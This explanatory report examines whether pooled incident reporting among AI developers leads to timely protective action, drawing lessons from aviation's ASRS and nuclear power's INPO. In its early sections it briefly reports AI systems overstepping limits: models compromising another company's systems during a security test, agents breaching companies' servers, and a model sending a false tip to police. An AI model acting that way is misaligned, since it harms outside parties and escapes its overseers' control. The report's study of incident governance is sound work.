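# Does Pooled Early-Warning Reporting Among AI Developers Lead to Timely Response?

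## How a pooled warning is supposed to produce a response

In pooled early-warning reporting, several organisations send reports of dangers to a shared channel, whose operators pass warnings on to those who could act on them. American aviation has had such a system since 1975, and it has received more than two million reports. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) covers nine American industries with established incident reporting, including nuclear power, rail, dams and healthcare. AI developers began work on their own version in 2025. Collecting reports only helps if someone acts on them, so the question for AI is whether a warning from one developer leads the others to protect themselves in time.

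Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, build and test those models in broadly similar ways, so a weakness that one of them finds is likely to exist at the others too. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that after OpenAI's models compromised another AI company's systems during a security test in the summer of 2026, developers soon identified similar incidents at other firms, which nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. This is evidence of a shared weakness but not yet evidence for pooling, since OpenAI's disclosure was public and its rivals could read about it in the news. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, has since proposed a small international pilot for reporting AI incidents. According to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*, he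 argued that the lessons "should not be confined to one country or one company".

### Sharing, reporting and responding

The Frontier Model Forum's brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes the three activities in its title, which people tend to confuse. The Forum is an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

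Information sharing is the ongoing exchange of safety knowledge among firms, researchers and governments. It is usually voluntary, goes in several directions, and aims to prevent harm. For example, a firm might describe a new way around a model's safeguards before anyone has used it to do damage. Incident reporting is formal notice to an authority that an event meeting set criteria has occurred. It goes one way, typically from firm to regulator, and is usually required by law. Incident response is the work of containing, repairing and recovering from an incident. The affected developer does most of this work, under time pressure.

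A pooled warning usually reaches other developers through information sharing. It can also begin as an incident report, if the authority that receives the report passes the lesson on. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) raised the possibility of letting agencies share anonymised findings when other developers could benefit. Shutting down agents that have broken into someone's servers is incident response. A warning system is meant to produce a different response, such as a competitor hearing of the break-in and tightening its own test environment, where nothing has gone wrong yet. The competitor's response is timely if the protection is in place before the harm occurs or recurs, or within a stated deadline.

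Near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, do not clearly belong to either sharing or reporting. They also make up most of what there is to report. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents harmed nobody and fewer than 1% caused major harm. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are the companies that a broader duty would bind, would leave near misses mostly to voluntary channels. It argues that broad legal triggers bury the important reports and make firms more guarded about what they share. In *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, Zaheed Kara instead recommended extending the mandatory regimes to near misses and piloting safe harbours (rules that protect a reporter from some legal consequences if it meets stated conditions) so that firms come forward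 early.

### From event to action

Seven steps lie between a danger at one firm and a safer system at another: event, detection, report, pooling and analysis, alert, decision, and action. The alert is the warning that reaches someone who could act on it, as distinct from the report that prompted it. Each step after the event can add delay.

Someone first has to notice the event. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that the signs of an AI failure may be scattered across developers, cloud providers and the businesses that build on a model, so that no one organisation sees them all. Automated monitoring also leaves gaps. The paper cites a study of generative-AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

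Then the firm has to decide to tell someone. Engineers want to know what happened before they describe it, and lawyers want to assess the legal risk of describing it. The Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) includes a case in which an Anthropic model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website on 18 July; Anthropic disclosed it on 9 October, 83 days later. The dates alone don't show how much of that time passed before Anthropic found the event. Laws can cap part of this delay. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the EU's AI Act gives firms between 2 and 15 days to report a serious incident, depending on the kind of harm. California's SB 53 gives them 15 days, or 24 hours where there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Those deadlines apply to notifying an authority, so a firm may meet them without telling its rivals. Short deadlines may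 also lead a firm to send something unreliable because it hasn't finished its analysis. For the most severe incidents, Wei and Heim suggest a phased duty, with a bare notice soon after discovery and the findings later. That would suit a warning system well, because a rival can often take precautions based on a rough first notice.

Pooling adds delay because someone has to remove identifying details, match duplicates and work out which reports matter. Each relay can add more. In American public health, for example, case reports pass from local to state departments and then to the CDC, the national public health agency. AI has no standard classification of incidents, so an analyst may not recognise that two firms are describing the same failure. Many reports may also be of little use. *Motivations for Incident Reporting*, a textbook chapter on such systems, warns that many submissions only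 remind operators of hazards they already understand but find difficult to avoid.

Sending the alert requires a list of recipients and permission to tell them. The Forum's brief describes how information fails to reach the people who most need it because nobody is clearly responsible for receiving it. A recipient then has to check whether its own systems share the weakness, decide whether fixing it should displace other work, and make the change. In ordinary software, that may mean installing a patch. Wei and Heim note that AI safety failures are probabilistic and harder to fix at the level of the model, so a developer that fully believes an alert may still need time to act on it.

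Safety researchers have tried to measure how much learning is lost along such a chain. *Critical Steps in Learning From Incidents* (Drupsteen, Groeneweg and Zwetsloot, 2013) divided the process inside a single organisation into eleven steps, from reporting an incident to evaluating the action taken, and asked Dutch safety professionals how well their employers performed each one. Because the stages depend on one another (nobody can base a recommendation on an analysis that never took place), the researchers multiplied the proportions of successive stages that organisations performed correctly, which shows how losses compound. Organisations lost the most learning potential at the evaluation stage, where they check whether they carried out their actions and whether those actions worked. These results are based on respondents' opinions of their own workplaces, and the main analysis included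 303 respondents.

Here it is for a pooled warning, with invented figures. Suppose that 100 dangerous events occur.

- Developers detect 60 of them.
- They report half of those, which leaves 30.
- The shared channel passes on 80% of the reports, which makes 24 alerts.
- Recipients act in time on half of the alerts, which leaves 12.

No step in this example performs terribly, yet 88 of the 100 events produce no timely protection anywhere else. If recipients acted in time on every alert, the number of events that do produce it would rise from 12 to 24. Reporting every detected event would also raise it to 24, while perfect detection would raise it only to 20. These figures assume that the other steps stay the same, which may not hold. Twice as many reports would mean twice as many alerts for the same staff to read, and if the share they act on dropped from a half to a quarter, the number would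 return to 12. The example also treats each alert as having one recipient. With five rivals on the list, each alert leads to five decisions, which may well differ.

### What to measure

Three measures describe how well such a system works: participation, the share of alerts acted on, and time to action.

Participation depends on both how many eligible organisations report and how much of what they know they report, so a channel could enrol every developer and still receive very little of what they know. Wei and Heim give an example of each measure. Only 23 of 800 American railroad companies joined a confidential reporting system modelled on aviation's, while an estimated 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reach the American aviation regulator's reporting systems. These figures should not be compared as participation rates, because the first counts companies and the second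 counts events.

The share of alerts acted on is fairest when calculated only from alerts that applied to the recipient. A firm that doesn't have the weakness is right to do nothing, so a low share of all alerts may only mean that the channel sends them too widely.

Time to action measured from the alert covers only the recipient's response, while time measured from the event also includes how long the warning took to arrive. A firm that acts two days after an alert looks quick, but if the alert took three months to arrive, the harm may already have occurred. An average that leaves out firms that never act will also make the system look faster than it is.

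These numbers are hard to find for AI. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 credits the Forum's exchange with supporting members' safety work, but it doesn't give the number of alerts or any response times.

### Whether the alert caused the action

Even with good numbers, it would be hard to tell whether an alert caused a response. A developer that receives an alert on Monday and fixes the weakness on Friday may have acted on the alert, but it may also have found the weakness itself the week before, read about it in the press, or received a customer complaint. These other explanations are strong in the case of AI. GovAI notes that the public learned of the recent agent incidents from AI firms, companies that the agents had breached, government evaluators and independent researchers. A developer that tightened its tests afterwards could have been reacting to any of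 these sources.

If recipients would have taken 8 of the example's 12 timely actions anyway (another invented number), the alerts account for timely action in 4 of the original 100 events. The share of alerts acted on is still 50%, because it counts actions whether or not the alerts caused them.

A reporting regime can also reduce harm without any alert. Wei and Heim cite a study by Kesari, who found that requiring firms to report cybersecurity incidents to state attorneys general cut consumer complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average. They suggest the requirement may have deterred firms from unsafe practices. If so, we can't infer from the drop whether firms heed warnings about one another.

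The best way to tell whether an alert led a firm to fix a problem is to compare firms that received the alert with similar firms that did not, ideally chosen at random. If that comparison isn't possible, dated records help. They are fairly persuasive evidence when they show that a firm with no earlier record of the problem made a fix matching a detail found only in the alert. Showing only that the fix came after the alert is not enough.

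### Why a firm might not report

All of this assumes that somebody sends a report. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) argues that developers have the logs, documentation and knowledge of their own tools that a proper analysis needs, but have poor incentives to share some of what they find.

A simple inequality captures the choice. A firm that looks only to its own interest reports when

B + qF > C

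where B is the firm's own benefit from reporting, q is the chance that an incident it conceals will surface anyway, F is the extra cost it bears if that happens, and C is the legal and reputational cost of disclosure. Reporting brings in B and costs C. Silence costs nothing if the secret holds and F if it doesn't, or qF on average.

Suppose B = 1, F = 50 and C = 20, which are invented values in arbitrary units. When q is 0.2, B + qF is 11, which is less than C, so the firm stays silent. When q is 0.5, B + qF is 26, so the firm reports. The firm switches at q = 0.38. A government could get the firm to report at q = 0.2 by lowering C below 11, perhaps with a safe harbour, or by raising F above 95 with heavier penalties for concealment.

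*Reputation, Risk, and Visibility* (2025) models how visible a security failure becomes. Disclosure law guarantees a minimum visibility κ, and researchers, journalists or customers reveal what the law misses with probability δ. Applied to q, this gives q = κ + (1 − κ)δ. With no disclosure law and δ = 0.2, q is 0.2 and the firm in the example does not report. Adding a legal minimum of κ = 0.375 raises q to 0.5, which is enough to make the firm report.

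Laube and Böhme (2016), in *The economics of mandatory security breach reporting to authorities*, modelled regulators who audit firms and punish those that fail to report breaches. In the model, auditors cannot distinguish a firm that hid a breach from one that never noticed it. They concluded that it may be difficult to set a penalty at which the law does more good than harm. One implication is that if regulators punish concealment more harshly than ignorance, a firm has some reason not to look too closely, and detection then falls along with reporting.

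There is decent evidence that C affects behaviour. Wei and Heim found that individuals and companies commonly cite legal uncertainty and fear of liability among their main reasons for not reporting, and in one survey 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report if the law shielded their reports from use in court. Those findings rest on what people say, but Obaydin, Xu and Zurbruegg (2024), in *The unintended cost of data breach notification laws*, looked at what firms seem to have done in American states that adopted such laws at different times. The risk of a crash in firms' share prices rose afterwards, apparently because managers held back bad news to avoid an overreaction in the market. A duty to disclose can evidently increase the pressure to hide problems as well as the chance of being caught.

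The inequality also leaves out the effects on everyone else. Suppose the report would save each of four rivals 10 units of harm. The 40 units saved are twice what the firm loses by disclosing, but at q = 0.2 it still stays silent because none of the 40 comes to it. It may also gain from a competitor's trouble if customers switch. *Using Private and Public Assessments in Security Information Sharing Agreements* (2016) treats this as a game in which each firm chooses whether to disclose its security information. If the game is played once, its only Nash equilibrium (a set of choices from which no firm can gain by changing its own choice alone) is for no firm to disclose anything. Developers in a standing exchange play repeatedly, however. If members share less with a firm that holds back, reporting gives that firm more access to the others' warnings, so B is no longer 1.

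## Aviation: confidential reports and protection from punishment

American aviation's reporting system grew out of a crash similar to one that another airline had narrowly avoided six weeks earlier. On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, in cloud. A controller cleared it for the approach 44 nautical miles out without giving a minimum altitude. The captain took this to mean that he could immediately descend to 1,800 feet, which was safe only much closer to the airport. The aircraft hit a Virginia mountainside at about 1,670 feet, killing all 92 people on board.

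In the usual account, which NASA (2021) repeats, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same clearance and barely missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no way to tell other airlines.

The *Aircraft Accident Report* (1975) by the NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents, supports most of this but complicates it. The other airline, which the NTSB doesn't name, had started a programme in January 1974 that let pilots report anonymously and without punishment. In October a crew used it to report that they had descended to 1,800 feet too early and realised only after landing. The airline then contacted the Dulles control tower, run by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the aviation regulator. The airline's representative came away believing that controllers would in future give this clearance about 30 miles out and would watch the flights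 on radar when they had time. The airline also asked several of its pilots to read the approach chart. They all read it correctly, so the airline made no recommendation to the FAA and notified only its own crews.

Part of the warning did get out. Connell (2016), in *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System*, also states that the FAA had the information at the time. The information seems to have done little good, since the controller cleared Flight 514 from 44 miles out, not 30. According to the NTSB, the US Air Force and TWA itself had also told the FAA about the wider problem that pilots could misread the phrase "cleared for the approach". FAA witnesses testified that they knew of no potential misunderstanding, but the NTSB rejected this and listed the FAA's failure to act in time among the contributing factors.

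The earlier crew's experience never reached TWA's pilots, and the regulator didn't act on the general warning it already had. It is unclear whether a notice would have saved Flight 514. About half an hour before the crash, another pilot who received a similar clearance asked what altitude was safe and landed without trouble, which suggests that a little doubt could be enough. But TWA's captain saw a 3,400-foot minimum on his chart and decided that it didn't apply to him.

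### How a report becomes an alert

The FAA opened its own reporting programme in May 1975 and promised not to discipline most people who reported promptly. Pilots distrusted the programme, partly because they believed the FAA had manipulated or left out their data in an earlier study of near collisions (Eisenbraun, 1980, *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*). The programme also asked them to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, to take over. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976, run by NASA with FAA funding.

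Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics, dispatchers and drone operators can all report to ASRS, online or by post. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts read each report within five working days. The analysts are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics. They group reports of the same event and may telephone a reporter to clarify details. They then remove anything that could identify the reporter. ASRS returns the top of the form, which carries the reporter's name and address, as proof of filing and destroys the original report.

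A reporter gets two kinds of protection. The FAA may not use the report, or anything it learns from the report, in enforcement action. If the FAA finds out about a violation some other way, it may still record the violation, but it will not fine the person or suspend their licence, provided that

- the violation was inadvertent,
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence,
- the FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years, and
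- the person filed a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they became aware of it or should have.

Neither protection covers accidents or crimes. Reynard, who directed ASRS, explained in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that his staff forwarded reports of these, with names, to the NTSB or the Justice Department. He thought a reporting system could conceivably start without the waiver of penalties, but that the ban on using reports as evidence was essential.

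Analysts can turn a report into an alert if it describes a hazard that somebody could remove. In the early years, Eisenbraun wrote, they issued an alert only if the report was credible, the danger was not due to negligence, and they believed a feasible fix existed. ASRS now sends urgent warnings as Alert Bulletins and other warnings as For Your Information notices, and its staff discuss some of them with the FAA in a monthly teleconference.

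The alerts go mainly to organisations that can fix the hazard. NASA (2008) lists the 2007 recipients as the FAA (35%), manufacturers (35%) and airports (30%), with no airlines among them. A pilot in the position of TWA's captain would be more likely to learn of the hazard from a corrected chart, the ASRS database or its monthly newsletter than from an alert. ASRS can often protect hundreds of airlines by writing to one chart office. An exchange among AI developers would need to reach every exposed company, because the firm that has a weakness is usually also the one that has to repair it.

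### How many alerts lead to action

NASA's fiftieth-anniversary newsletter, *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), gives totals of more than 2.3 million reports and 8,150 alerts, or about one alert for every 280 reports. In February 2026, ASRS received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts. Most reports never lead to alerts, but analysts also use them for research and to spot patterns.

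ASRS can ask recipients to act on an alert but cannot require them to. Connell gives the best figures on how they respond. Between 2006 and 2015, ASRS issued 2,212 alerts and received 939 replies, a response rate of 42%. The table sorts the replies by content. The last column is calculated from her figures and assumes one reply per alert.

| What the recipient replied | Share of replies | Share of all alerts |
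|---|---|---|
| Acted because of the alert | 21% | 9% |
| Began to act because of the alert, but had not finished | 11% | 5% |
| Had begun to act before the alert came | 15% | 6% |
| Was still investigating | 5% | 2% |
| Agreed, but saw no problem or could not solve it | 10% | 4% |
| Disputed the facts | 22% | 9% |
| Had too little information to act | 12% | 5% |
| Had no jurisdiction, or did not need to reply | 4% | 2% |
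| No reply | – | 58% |

ASRS therefore has evidence of completed action for roughly one alert in eleven. The true share is probably higher, because some recipients may have fixed the hazard without replying. It could also be a little lower, because several recipients can reply to the same alert.

Some of these alerts may have given the recipient nothing to fix. Setting aside replies in which the recipient disputed the facts, saw no problem, lacked information or lacked jurisdiction, and cases where no answer was needed, leaves 55% of the replies. In well over half of those, the recipient had acted or begun to act because of the alert, and in about a quarter it was already acting when the alert came. This is useful evidence on whether alerts cause action, although the recipients reported it themselves and might prefer to say that they were already acting.

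Manufacturers appear to reply less often than other recipients. In eight of the ten years, the response rate was higher when manufacturers were excluded; in 2006, for example, it was 55% without them and 35% overall. That's not encouraging for AI, where the recipients would be the companies that build the product. The FAA gets a copy of every alert and replied to 325 of the 2,212, although many of those were for someone else to handle.

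None of these figures shows how long it took to act on a report. NASA lists some successes, including a Los Angeles airport representative who promised to enlarge and move a painted X that crews might miss in bad weather, and an FAA office that expected to correct a mismatched chart by 5 October 2023. But NASA chose these examples, so they may not be typical, and both describe planned fixes rather than completed ones. The nuclear industry, by contrast, checks whether plants have followed up its warnings.

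### When legal protection changed

If fear of punishment keeps people quiet, reports should rise when the law protects reporters and fall when that protection ends. The FAA ran something like a test of this with near collisions in the air. Some airlines had earlier set up anonymous programmes, but these failed because pilots feared federal discipline, according to an entry from the FAA's historical chronology reproduced in Brown's *FAA History Lesson* (2008). The FAA had invited voluntary reports since 1959. From 1 January 1968, it also offered immunity from enforcement to people involved in the near collisions reported to it, under an official circular, *Near Midair Collision Study* (FAA, 1968). A second circular, *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (FAA, 1969), extended the offer to the end of 1971.

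The FAA then let the immunity lapse because it believed later data had confirmed what it learned in the first year. *FAA History Lesson* (Brown, 2007) collects the chronology's entries on the programme, which contain no counts of reports from before, during or after it. The episode therefore shows why the FAA thought immunity was necessary, but not how many more reports immunity produced.

In *Learning from Incidents* (2007), Christensen, an official at the Danish aviation authority, wrote that freedom-of-information law forced the authority to reveal the contents of its reports in 1997. In 1998, the authority received half as many reports as in 1996.

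Parliament responded in 2001 with a law that made reporting compulsory and confidential. According to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024), an entry in an online aviation safety reference, people who report within 72 hours are immune from prosecution and discipline, except in cases of accidents, sabotage, substance abuse or gross negligence. Officials who break confidentiality and professionals who fail to report both commit an offence.

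Reports of operational problems in flight then rose by more than 75%, according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), which covers the law's first two years. Air traffic controllers also began to report kinds of events that the authority had not heard about before. The increase lasted. The authority received 3,617 reports in 2002, and Christensen put the average at about 3,700 a year up to March 2007.

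It is unclear how much of the increase came from the protection from punishment, because Denmark changed three things at once, and a legal duty to report could have produced much of the increase by itself. Part of it may also have been recovery. If flight reports had fallen by half along with the rest and were still at that level when the law came in, a 75% increase would have brought them back to only about 88% of their 1996 level. The fall after 1997 seems to be cleaner evidence than the rise after 2001, because the main change then was that reporters lost their confidentiality. However, it still comes from one country with no comparison group.

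Until 1979, one timely report to the American system, ASRS, protected everyone involved in the event. Eisenbraun reports that the FAA's head, Langhorne Bond, proposed to abolish this waiver because it got in the way of enforcement, then settled for a narrower one after pilots' groups objected. Reporting still grew, from about 400 reports a month in ASRS's early days to 8,841 a month in 2023. That makes it hard to argue that reporters need blanket immunity, but it doesn't show that narrowing the waiver had no effect, because other things pushed the numbers up. Many airlines now run their own reporting programmes and send copies of the reports to ASRS. Controllers' reports rose from about 1% of ASRS's intake to about 10% after they got a similar programme, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs*.

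Counts can change even when nobody reports any differently. In *Aviation Safety*, a briefing for Congress, Moore (1987) explained that the FAA used to log near collisions only after inspectors had investigated them, and that some reports never reached headquarters. When the agency corrected its procedures, its count rose from 286 to 475 for 1983 and from 299 to 589 for 1984.

A large, sudden change in the number of reports soon after a new law is some evidence that the law mattered, but a before-and-after count can't show which parts of the law mattered or whether flying became safer. Officials have treated both falling and rising counts as good news. In the early 1980s, the FAA cited falling near-collision reports as a sign of safety. Forty years later, AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’* relayed NASA's view that a surge in reports was a good sign, with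 intake projected to be 52% above its 2020 level. But far fewer people flew in 2020, the first year of the pandemic, and ASRS received slightly more reports in 2019 than in 2023.

Denmark has evidence that reports led to action, which is more useful than a count of reports. Its early reports revealed many situations in which an aircraft might have strayed onto a runway, so the authority ran a safety campaign in autumn 2002. Analysts found that the problem was mainly leisure flying at one airport with a complicated layout. Christensen reported 23 runway incursions by Danish private aircraft in 2002, 52 in 2003 and 9 in 2006. The campaign may well have worked, and it may also have encouraged people to report more at first, which would explain the jump in 2003.

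### What voluntary reports cannot measure

The main criticism of systems like ASRS is that voluntary reports cannot measure how common a hazard is. The number of reports depends on who notices an event, who bothers to report it and who wants protection from punishment. If reports of a faulty instrument double, the fault may have spread, or more pilots may be reporting it because they read about it in a newsletter.

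The FAA's near-collision study found that most of the hazardous near misses reported in 1968 happened in congested airspace near large airports with air traffic control. The NTSB studied that year's 38 collisions and found that most happened in uncongested airspace, at or near airports without air traffic control. Anyone who had used the near-miss reports to decide where collisions were most likely would have looked in the wrong place. Some of the difference may be real, since crowded airspace could produce many close passes that end safely, but the reports alone are not enough to determine how much.

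Reynard replied that other systems gather statistics, while ASRS asks the people involved why an event happened. He noted that more than 70% of reports included admissions of human error, which a radar record would not contain. He also defended reports that look trivial, saying that several together can point to a real problem.

This answer works well for alerts, because one credible report of a misleading sign is enough reason to check the sign, however rare such signs are. It is less useful to an official who has to decide which of two hazards to tackle first, or who wants to know whether last year's alert reduced the danger. Participation is hard to measure for the same reason. NASA (2013) estimated that about 1.14 million people could report to ASRS, but nobody knows how many events they saw and did not report. NASA also concedes that the number of accidents its system has prevented is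 unknowable.

### Individual reporters and companies

ASRS protects individuals. Pilots who make a mistake worry about their licence, and the FAA can promise not to suspend it because it controls licensing. AI developers report as firms, which worry about lawsuits, customers and regulators in several countries. No single agency can remove all of those worries, so a safe harbour for AI would need to cover more than the ASRS waiver does.

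Anonymity is also harder for a firm than for an individual. Taking a name off a report works well when a million people could have written it, but there are only a handful of frontier developers, so a rival might guess the source from the technical details. Aviation groups had a similar concern in 1976, and Eisenbraun recorded that they got airline names and aircraft makes and models removed from the database. Later alerts did name aircraft types, and a manufacturer could hardly check for a fault without knowing which aircraft had it. An AI developer would face the same trade-off, since the details that reveal who sent a warning may be the ones a recipient needs to test its own model.

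ASRS also lets employees report without going through their employer. In October 1974 the airline decided whom to warn, and it concluded that its crew's mistake called for no recommendation to the FAA. Since 1976 a crew in that position has been able to write to NASA directly. If an AI exchange accepts reports only from companies, each company decides whether to warn the others, even when its own engineers think the others should know.

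## Nuclear power: shared reports with checked follow-up

The American nuclear industry built its warning system after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power plant in Pennsylvania. Engineers at three organisations had spotted the danger more than a year earlier, but nobody passed their warnings on to the companies that ran the reactors.

### The warnings before Three Mile Island

Babcock & Wilcox supplied the reactors at Three Mile Island and at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio. High pressure keeps the cooling water in these reactors liquid, and a relief valve opens if the pressure rises too far. If the valve sticks open, water escapes and the pressure falls, so the remaining water can start to boil. The steam then pushes water up into the tank where operators read the water level, and the gauge shows plenty of water even though the reactor is losing it.

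This happened at Davis-Besse on 24 September 1977. Derivan, the shift supervisor on duty that day, described the event in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*. The operators trusted the gauge and interfered with the emergency water supply. No serious harm followed because the reactor was running at only 9% of full power and the crew closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes.

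At Three Mile Island, on 28 March 1979, the valve was stuck open for more than two hours. The operators cut the emergency water from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100, and the reactor core was severely damaged. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), usually called the Kemeny Commission, found that the core would have survived despite the open valve if the operators had left the emergency water running.

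Babcock & Wilcox and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, had investigated the Davis-Besse event. Thirteen months before the accident, a senior Babcock & Wilcox engineer wrote in an internal memo that the same event at full power would quite possibly have damaged the core. He urged the company to give operators clear instructions, but it didn't. An NRC official had raised a similar concern in January 1978. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, sent Babcock & Wilcox his own analysis that April and waited nine months for a reply. Relief valves had stuck open at the company's plants nine times before the accident, and it hadn't told its customers about those failures either. The Kemeny Commission concluded that heeding the memo could have prevented the accident.

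Detection, reporting and analysis had all worked, at least in part, but no alert went out. The Kemeny Commission called this a lack of "closure", meaning that people raised and studied safety issues without resolving them or telling those who most needed to know.

An alert might still have arrived too late. At Three Mile Island, analysts with no nuclear background screened reports from other plants, and their summaries sometimes took several months to reach the right people. The reviewer in the training department often took several more months to read them, and the department taught other plants' experience in a single two-hour class each year. If each "several months" means four, a lesson would have taken 8 to 20 months to reach operators, depending on the date of the next class, and the memo was written only 13 months before the accident. New operating instructions sent directly by the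 reactor's supplier could well have reached operators faster.

The plant had also responded badly to a warning of its own. A relief valve had stuck open there a year before the accident, and the company responded by installing a light in the control room. The light showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, and it was part of the reason the operators thought the valve was shut on the day of the accident. Anyone checking whether the plant had acted would have found the new light, but would have seen the problem only by asking what it measured.

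### How INPO follows up

The US nuclear industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the Three Mile Island accident. Its staff screen event reports from the plants and rank them by significance. They send every plant recommendations based on the most significant events, and INPO review teams later check whether each plant has acted on them. ASRS, the aviation system, can only ask recipients of its alerts for a reply.

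World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports a 2010 explanation by INPO's president, Jim Ellis, of what backs its recommendations. Teams from INPO and other power companies review every American reactor about every two years. They report their criticisms to the plant's chief executive in person, and the industry's collective insurer considers the plant's numerical rating when it sets the price of insurance. During its first 15 years, INPO also persuaded some companies to shut down plants, or delay starting them, until they fixed specific safety problems.

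Ellis credited this approach with large improvements. In the 1980s a typical American reactor produced about 63% of its maximum possible output and shut down automatically about seven times a year. By 2010 it produced about 91%, and the average reactor had no automatic shutdowns. Workers' routine radiation exposure had fallen by a factor of six.

These are big changes, but Ellis was describing his own organisation's record, and there is no group of similar plants without INPO to compare them with. INPO also sets standards and works on training, so we can't tell from the figures how much its event reports contributed. Output is also a poor guide to some dangers, because a reactor can keep producing power while a part corrodes, until the part fails.

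### Why operators accept inspection

In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees drew on more than a hundred interviews to explain how the industry changed, and he saw INPO as a powerful force behind the change. As the title suggests, he thought nuclear operators depend on one another's safety, because an accident at one company may turn the public and the government against all of them.

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which looked to nuclear power for lessons after the 2010 spill, claimed that the reaction to Three Mile Island had stopped the American nuclear industry from expanding for more than three decades. This probably overstates the accident's effect, since high construction costs also discouraged companies from building plants. But the motive works as long as operators believe that another accident would be ruinous.

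A shared reputation gives a firm more reason to report. In the earlier example, the firm stayed silent because the benefit of reporting was 11 units and the harm from disclosure was 20. Suppose now that an accident at a rival would do the firm 1,000 units of harm, and that its report would lower the chance of one by a percentage point. This adds 10 units to the benefit of reporting, for a total of 21, so the firm reports because the benefit now exceeds the harm.

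Shared risk gives nuclear operators a reason to accept inspection. A company that has fixed a fault can still suffer if another company ignores the same warning, so it may let inspectors into its own plant if they also inspect everyone else's. But because bad news about one company hurts the others, they also have a common interest in keeping it from the public. And a company short of money may gamble that nothing will go wrong, whatever its peers think.

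The NRC can fine such a company or order its plant to shut down. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling therefore treated self-policing as a supplement to government oversight. It also described a much less helpful industry body, the American Petroleum Institute. The institute set voluntary standards for oil companies but opposed mandatory safety management systems and changes to incident reporting that would have helped identify risks. Ellis said that INPO, by contrast, is legally barred from advocating for nuclear power.

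### Davis-Besse in 2002

On 5 March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant found a cavity in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a thin stainless-steel liner, which was not designed to hold back the pressurised water, was still doing so. GAO, the investigative agency of Congress, called this the most serious safety issue at an American commercial nuclear plant since Three Mile Island.

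Many warnings had circulated. According to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*, the agency had issued 17 documents about boric acid leaks or corrosion since 1980, and INPO had issued 18 since 1981, mostly on the same subject. In 1987, boric acid had damaged the lids of two other American reactors, Turkey Point 4 and Salem 2. In 1993, INPO sent operators a detailed account of a cracked nozzle at Bugey, a French plant, and asked them to look for better ways to detect such cracks.

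Many staff at Davis-Besse believed that boric acid on a hot reactor lid would dry out and do little damage. They were generally unaware that acid at other plants had stayed wet and corroded steel much faster than expected. Their own plant had similar damage in 1998, when boric acid dissolved one nut on a valve completely and another by 93%. The plant gave some staff an hour of training that covered reddish-brown deposits as a sign of corroding steel. In 2000, workers found so much reddish-brown acid on the lid that their camera got stuck in it. They removed some of it, took the cleaning equipment away after a day to keep to schedule, and restarted the reactor.

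In the 1990s the plant had cut its engineering staff by 44%. At least 11 times, it also put off a modification that would have made the lid easier to inspect and clean. Another warning about boric acid would probably have done little to change either decision.

The NRC's task force identified several checks that could have caught the problem.

| Year | Check | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | The NRC reported on an audit of corrosion programmes at ten plants, including Davis-Besse | It rated Davis-Besse satisfactory but recommended formal training and written inspection records, then didn't check whether the plant had added them |
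| 1991 | The NRC wrote a procedure for inspecting these programmes | It never used the procedure at Davis-Besse and cancelled it in 2001 |
| 1999 | The NRC closed its review of the plant's response to a 1997 letter about cracked nozzles | It used a form letter and made no inspection |
| 2000 | The plant's own auditors assessed the cleaning of the lid | They praised it on the basis of paperwork, without looking at the lid or the videotapes |

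The NRC's lack of follow-up seems to have extended well beyond one plant. *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who*, a report by the watchdog group POGO, counted 389 high-priority safety improvements that operators claimed to have made but the NRC had not verified.

INPO's reviews didn't prevent the damage either. The task force thought Davis-Besse could have found leaking nozzles as early as 1996. With one visit every two years, INPO's teams would have come about three times between then and 2002. Having two inspecting bodies may also have given less protection than it seemed to. In 1994, the NRC compared its assessment of Davis-Besse with INPO's and found them essentially the same. Both bodies looked at samples of the plant's activities, so their agreement was weak evidence about anything neither had sampled.

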